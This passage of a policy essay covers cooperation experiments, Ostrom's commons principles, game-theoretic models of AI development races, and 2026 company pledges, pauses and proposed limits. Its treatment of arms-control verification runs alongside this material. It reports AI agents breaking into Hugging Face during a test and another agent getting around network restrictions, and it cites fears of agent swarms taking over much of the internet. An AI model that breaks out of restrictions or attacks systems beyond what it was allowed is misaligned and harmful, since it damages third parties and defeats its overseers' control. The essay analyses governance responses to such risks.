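However, punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran games with 7,100 participants under 360 combinations of rules. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but reduced the share of the possible gains that groups earned from 71 to 63 per cent. In the second set, the share fell from 72 to 68 per cent, a difference that could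 be due to chance. The effect varied widely with the rules. Under one combination in the second set, punishment reduced the share from 72 to 40 per cent, and under another it raised it from 63 to 81 per cent.

Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. The size of a penalty relative to its cost hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics to predict the results. As a group, the academics did no better than members of the public, so governments should probably test penalties before relying on expert opinion about them.

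Players may also punish people who cooperate. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from the same game in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves. An agreement between countries with different ideas of fair punishment could face the same problem.

Talking can help groups cooperate even without punishment. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight a shared resource that returned less to each player the more heavily the group used it. The table gives results from the version in which players had enough tokens to overuse the resource badly.

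| What players could do | Share of the possible gain they earned | Share left after fines and the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% | 21% |
| Fine each other | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then fine each other under rules set by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to set up their own fines | 93% | 90% |

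Fines alone left players worse off than no fines, because players spent so much on them. Groups that talked and then adopted their own fines did best, since they seldom had to use them. But groups that chose to have fines may already have been more willing to cooperate.

Talking may help because players can agree on what each should do and which breaches deserve a penalty. It also helps willing players keep going. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages in a collective-risk game did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders, but that cooperative players who exchanged them coped better when the group fell behind its target.

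In all these games, players could punish a free rider while continuing to contribute. Irwin (2008), in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, lists this among the conditions that promote cooperation. States often have only the cruder option of withdrawing their own cooperation, and a government that relaxes its own safety rules in response to a rival's reckless research punishes everyone, not only the rival.

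### Technology races and artificial players

Most players in these experiments were students or online volunteers playing for small sums. Larger sums may not change much, since Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser (2008) raised the stakes in a public-good game in South Africa and found no significant effect on cooperation or punishment. A more serious weakness is that players could save money by not contributing but could not earn money by making the danger worse, whereas an AI company that takes risks may win customers from its rivals.

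*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which 338 online participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. The player who got further won a large bonus. Unsafe choices raised the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out all their earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

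The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns and found that players chose unsafe development more often after a rival had done so. If a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

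These later findings are less secure because the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance, and the design can't be used to prove that one player's move caused the other's. Players in this race competed for a prize, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. In Milinski's game, the whole group shared the loss, but nobody gained a prize for causing it. AI development combines a prize with a shared loss, which could make cooperation harder than in either game.

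Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which companies increasingly use to act for people. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play Milinski's game at 11 levels of risk. Four paid about an equal share of the target whether the chance of loss was 10 or 100 per cent. Four also paid when the chance was zero and paying achieved nothing, though most of these paid much less when told that only their own earnings mattered.

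In the same study, six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time by each paying exactly their share. When one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups of models that paid more than their share could make up the shortfall. A safety agreement that assumes perfect compliance can likewise fail if one party does less than its share.

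Other tests of language models give different results. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in AI races with two to five players and found that the models responded very differently to opponents and to their position in the race. Just changing how the models gave their answers could alter their later choices. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human players at present, but their behaviour will matter if governments or companies let them negotiate.

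### Communities that govern themselves

People in field studies have far more at stake than players in a laboratory. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that sustained a shared resource, some for centuries, with others that failed. It covers common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to exclude people and one person's use leaves less for the rest.

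In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half the fines. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took another's spot would meet its rightful user that morning. Neither community needed the government to set catches or count cows. But the fishers of Bodrum, also in Turkey, failed to limit their numbers as the fleet grew, and their incomes fell.

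Ostrom found eight features that successful communities tended to share, which she called design principles. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies them to AI, lists them:

1. The resource and its users have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors are accountable to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
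6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. Larger systems have several levels of governance, with smaller bodies inside bigger ones.

In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found the principles well supported. This evidence is mainly correlational, because nobody assigned the principles to communities at random. Some communities may have adopted good rules because their members already trusted one another.

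### From a village to a global technology

Clear boundaries are the hardest principle to satisfy. A village can list its members and fence its meadow, but anyone can copy a published virus sequence or a downloadable AI model. Governments can set clearer boundaries where a technology depends on scarce equipment or materials. They can register the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, account for enriched uranium and track large purchases of AI chips.

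Monitoring also depends on whether the activity is visible. Alanya's fishers could monitor each other with almost no extra effort because they were already on the water. Researchers can't see what other laboratories are doing, so outsiders have to inspect them. International inspectors have done this for nuclear material since the early 1960s. A very large AI training run uses enough chips and electricity to leave traces, but a small team modifying a virus may leave none.

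Graduated penalties depend on the community being able to survive the first offence. A small fine works as a warning and preserves goodwill towards someone who made an honest mistake. Regulators can use such penalties for late incident reports, missed inspections or poor record-keeping to correct careless organisations before they cause serious harm. The penalties are useless against someone who releases a pandemic virus. They are also hard to apply between states, because nobody has the authority to collect the fine.

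The requirement that affected people help make the rules goes unmet for a different reason. A herder who puts too many cows on a pasture will see their own animals go hungry, but most victims of a pandemic that began in a laboratory would have had no vote on the laboratory's rules. Elected governments can represent their own citizens, but not those of other countries.

The other principles are easier to approximate. National regulators can adapt common standards to local conditions, and companies can agree on arbitration. Governments would also have to let developers cooperate on safety, because competition law may treat an agreement to slow development as a cartel. Nuclear power is already governed at nested levels, since operators answer to national regulators and most states also accept international inspections.

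Ostrom was cautious about applying lessons from villages to the whole world. In a 1999 article, she and four colleagues warned that global cooperation must cope with cultural differences, faster change, the need for every state to consent, and having only one planet on which to experiment. Ostrom (2002) still treated the effects of group size and of differences between members as theoretical puzzles.

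### Many centres of decision

For global problems, Ostrom proposed polycentric governance, in which many bodies at different levels make rules somewhat independently. She argued in 2009 that cities, regions and countries should not wait for a world treaty before reducing greenhouse gas emissions. Many ways of reducing emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, and each place can learn from what others have tried. Safety measures for other technologies can have local benefits too. Better containment protects a laboratory's own staff, and better computer security protects an AI company's secrets.

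Small agreements can also make large ones easier to reach. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, cite the common view that China and the United States announced joint plans to reduce emissions partly to encourage less willing countries. They also report that most experts see agreements among a few countries as compatible with global ones.

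*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that communities already govern some AI resources collectively. Such projects show that people can cooperate to run a shared resource, but restraining a rival who refuses to take part is harder.

Polycentric governance works best when every contribution reduces the danger a little, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It is much less reliable when protection depends on the least careful participant. In 2009 several companies that make DNA to order formed a consortium and agreed to vet customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Their checks make it harder to obtain a dangerous sequence, but a customer they refuse can still try a company outside the consortium.

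## Safety in a race between companies

An AI company can profit from taking risks if that gets it to market before its rivals. Whether it takes those risks depends partly on what it knows about its rivals, and two models of the race give opposite results on whether that knowledge makes disaster more likely.

### A contest with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore creates a 30 per cent chance of disaster, whatever safety levels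 the other teams chose.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with no enmity doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions, because it is usually too far behind.

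Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for teams with different amounts of information. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

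Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

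Information about capability can make teams less safe. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability and have both chosen full safety. If one of them lowered its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning would rise by 5 percentage points. But it already wins half the time, and a tenth of those wins would now be disasters, so the gain and the loss are both about 0.05 and it has no reason to change. A team that knows it is weak, however, will probably lose anyway, so it loses little by cutting safety and might win by doing so.

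When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it prefers a nearly even chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can rule this out only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3. At that level, a rival that took no precautions could only tie, and the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

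Full openness can still be safer than partial secrecy when there is little enmity between teams. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.1, the risk is 39 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 10 per cent if each also knows the other's.

The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. AI companies release new models every few months and can change course between releases.

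### Companies that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies. Each can change how fast its capability grows at any time, choosing a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1 whatever the companies do.

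The more capable company sets the frontier. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the safety threshold. It occurs at a rate called the hazard and permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until the safety threshold rises to the frontier.

A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Suppose α exceeds β by 0.2, the safety threshold rises at half the racing speed, and the companies discount future profits at 0.3 a year. They start level with each other and with the threshold, and each earns 1 a year. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

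If both companies pace, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 0.1 a year. Each company is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year until a disaster ends them, and each company is worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.1, or just under a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. Above that hazard, both companies would be better off if both paced.

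The companies may still race, because each loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each gives up half of α − β, or 0.1 a year, when both slow to half speed. A company that slows down alone gives up half of α, or 0.3 a year, because its rival keeps advancing. If the two were level, slowing down alone doesn't make the company safer either, because the rival then sets the frontier. At a hazard of 0.2, a company whose rival always races is worth 3.3 if it races too and 1.7 if it slows down.

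A company can reduce the danger by itself only if it has a lead, and only until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above 0.3, this temporary reduction is worth more than the growth the leader gives up, so it is no longer an equilibrium for every company to race.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster per year | Each company's value if both pace | Each company's value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
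|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 18% | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.4 | 33% | 5 | 2 | Pacing only |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt, in which each company will pace if it expects the other to. In the top row, both companies prefer the race, even though a disaster is more likely than not within 14 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, so the public could want a race stopped long before the companies did. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to others.

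Companies can also wait too long. At a hazard of 0.2, both companies would earn more by racing on than by pausing for safety to catch up with the frontier if that took more than about 1.6 years. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of the racing speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.15.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

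Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that the companies can see each other's progress, and suppose instead that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its release. A company can use that time to race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lasting lead. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is shorter than about 2.9 years. With a hazard of 0.12, the limit is about six months. If the hidden period is longer than the limit, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from pacing but each would gain more by racing in secret.

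Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually increases the danger, because the teams in their model act only once. In a continuing race, a company may be deterred from racing ahead because it expects its rival to respond. Real companies probably face both effects. A company may skip tests if it learns that a rival is about to overtake it, but proof that the rival is keeping to a limit may reassure it. An inspector could reassure companies without revealing who was ahead by reporting only whether each was within the limit.

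Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden AI model does no harm until its release. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Secret development can therefore be more dangerous than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as well as harder to deter.

### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy of not pausing unless it had a significant lead. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that is level with its rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone. But a company that just wanted to keep racing would have made the same change.

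By June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

Staff at several companies then asked for outside help. In July 2026 they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by September. According to the statement, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, comparing AI that rapidly improves itself to a "runaway nuclear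 chain reaction" and saying that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, it paused further work in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent in another training run got around network restrictions.

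These pauses show that an AI company will sometimes slow down alone. But they followed OpenAI's own failures, when carrying on could have led to another breach, lawsuits or stricter regulation. Stopping to repair a fault is different from giving up an advantage the company could have kept. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic was exploiting OpenAI's trouble, because it must have trained the model earlier.

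Ten days before that release, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

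Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreements, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

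On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord relies mainly on self-regulation, with four layers of oversight, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Its milestones fall in December 2026, so the companies' conduct in the autumn cannot show whether they will meet them. Without penalties, the accord could help only if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to cooperate if the others do, and the companies show each other that they are keeping their promises.

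### A common limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on measurable capability limits and not cross them until they have better ways to monitor AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. These limits would be a rough version of the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects further transformative abilities to appear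 when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Comparing companies on this measure is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If one splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring prediction per character of the same text would largely solve this.

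Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could appear to be within the limit. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

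Altman supported the idea and suggested discussing it as part of the companies' work under the White House accord. OpenAI also published years of its internal measurements, which gave competitors new information. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan leaves open what the safety milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Until developers settle those questions, companies have no limit to follow.

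### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

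Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt.

Anthropic thus appears to have slowed down without an agreement or a recent accident compelling it to. Amodei has long argued that such steps can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, careful companies gain staff and customers, which offsets part of what they lose by slowing down. He admits that a company has more influence on others when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. TheZvi replies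 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the best current safety practice is still woefully inadequate, so a race towards it does not justify a race towards more powerful AI.

Tech Trenches sees much less restraint in the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. It had also disclosed the delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. When Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure a month later, the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher.

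Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, because false statements to investors in a prospectus can have legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was moved. The share price is poor evidence of how much the delay hurt the company. A major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares, and investors may have liked other parts of the announcement. How much progress the company gave up depends on what its researchers did during the delay, because they could still improve existing models.

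The research time lost to the 14-day rule is easier to estimate. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster than its predecessor did, going without it for 14 days loses a little over one day of progress. If it doubles the speed of research, the loss is seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little now and would slow it more if AI began to improve itself quickly. The exemption for safety work weakens the rule, because the same experiment can sometimes make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

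The delay is fair evidence that a leading company will accept a short setback on its own, but not that it would stay behind if a rival refused to slow down. An outsider also couldn't tell from Anthropic's account alone whether the next delay was real.

### Evaluators and competition law

Embedded evaluators could make such delays easier to check. Under Amodei's plan, staff from an independent body such as METR would have the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee.

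In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators help by shortening the time a company can race undetected. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. A confidential report to the company's own managers might improve safety, but it would not reassure a competitor deciding whether to slow down.

Evaluators have also received less access than promised. TheZvi reports that the companies are not showing them everything employees can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This problem is difficult because the details that would best prove a company's restraint may also be the most useful to its competitors. Evaluators could publish a simple finding, such as whether a training run had started, and keep the evidence secret, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluators.

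Even companies that trusted each other might hesitate to agree on a slowdown, because competition law can prohibit rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever benefits the companies claim. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of legal trouble may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this is clearly beneficial.

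An article in Lawfare argues that a joint pause by AI companies may be very valuable but is also the hardest case legally. It quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Another Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say publicly that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also suggests safe harbours, which are legal protections for cooperation that meets set conditions.

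Guidance on research would remove a needless obstacle at little risk. Protection for a joint pause needs tighter conditions, because companies could use it to keep competitors out or prices up. For example, a government could approve a particular limit for a fixed period and forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers. In the meantime, US law allows a company to slow down on its own, even if its reason is that it expects a rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires only such independent decisions, as long as each company can see what the other is doing.

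### Liability and mandatory rules

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would add little incentive to avoid the final disaster, because that already costs the companies all their future profits. It could still discourage racing if racing also caused smaller accidents. Suppose damages for those accidents took a fifth of the profits of companies that raced. Each company would then be worth 0.8/(0.1 + hazard) if both raced, and pacing together would be more profitable once the hazard was above 0.06, compared with 0.1 without the damages.

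Victims would have to prove their case, and courts often take years to decide. A company may release several more models in that time. In passages that TheZvi quotes, Amodei wants to keep existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety.

A mandatory rule could directly remove the advantage of racing. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, racing doubles a company's value compared with pacing when its rival races. A penalty that took more than half of a racing company's profits would make pacing the better choice, even for a company that expected its rival to break the rule. Such a penalty is large, but a government could conceivably impose it, and could also forbid a training run.

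Amodei has argued for compulsory testing since at least June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that a presidential order on AI did not go far enough. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Every leading developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a model makes research 10 per cent faster, a 90-day wait would set its developer back about eight days, compared with just over one day under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Because the law would bind all US developers, none would lose ground to another by obeying it.

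The benefit depends on enforcement. TheZvi supports risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy that it actually follows. Large developers could also shape the rules in their own favour through regulatory capture, discussed earlier.

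Another common objection to national rules is that they don't bind foreign competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models and methods they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

The US government has shown it can delay AI products. According to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. The government had published few rules for these decisions, so companies could not easily predict which model it would stop next. Controls on release also do not cover models that a company is still testing or using internally, and OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they attacked Hugging Face.

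## Agreements between rival states

A government that slows its own AI developers risks less if rival governments do the same. Limits on weapons have a similar appeal, because two rivals that both halve their forces save money and neither becomes weaker relative to the other. Yet arms control agreements are rare, and states do most of their arming without them. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019).

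Rival states may both want a limit but disagree about its terms. Suppose equal limits would save two rivals 10 each, while limits that favoured one of them would save it 14 and the other 6. Both would gain from either agreement, but each may hold out for better terms and keep arming in the meantime. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces the idea of this conflict between shared gains and each side's wish for the best deal to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon added that states may bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because good terms are then worth a longer wait.

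Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the more familiar explanation, only partly explains why rival states fail to reach agreements, because a state that intends to keep its promise could prove this by letting inspectors go anywhere. Their theory explains why states so often refuse such inspections.

### What inspectors need to see

Suppose a state has promised not to build a weapon but could spend 1 unit a year on a secret programme with a 20 per cent chance of success each year. Success would leave the state 30 units better off than keeping its promise, and getting caught would leave it 20 units worse off. Before counting the risk of getting caught, a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 5 units. Because the programme fails 80 per cent of the time, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detecting a failed attempt reaches about 31 per cent. If the chance of success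 were only 10 per cent a year, an 11 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

Spies and satellites can sometimes show whether a state is cheating on an agreement without its help. Otherwise the state has to admit inspectors, who may also discover gaps in its defences. Suppose the agreement is worth 65 to the inspecting state and a surprise attack is worth 60. Discovering such gaps might raise the value of an attack to 70, and the inspecting state would then do better to attack. The other state can foresee this and refuse to admit inspectors.

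Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than a state can safely give. Their model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding something. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections of that office and of his palaces could have shown his enemies how to reach him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed this danger. But Iraq also planned to restart its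 programmes after sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking that they hadn't would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

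The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that careful design can ease the trade-off. The treaty banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The negotiators settled for more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

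These cases support the theory, but officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can use secrecy as an excuse. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes spending that would have occurred without the trade-off.

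### Two features of dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe identify two features of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

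| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970: almost no limits |

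Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. In five cases, the technology had many uses, and its military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Only one of the five led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification.

Anti-satellite weapons are among the harder technologies to limit by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have resolved such concerns, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

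Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this important success, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but it later put its missiles in silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on launch pads. Satellites improved at about the same time as the rockets changed, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

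The wider pattern is suggestive, but the researchers graded the technologies themselves, and only five cases are in the worst group. States may also have had less interest in limiting some of those technologies.

### What high compliance can hide

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this may only mean the treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

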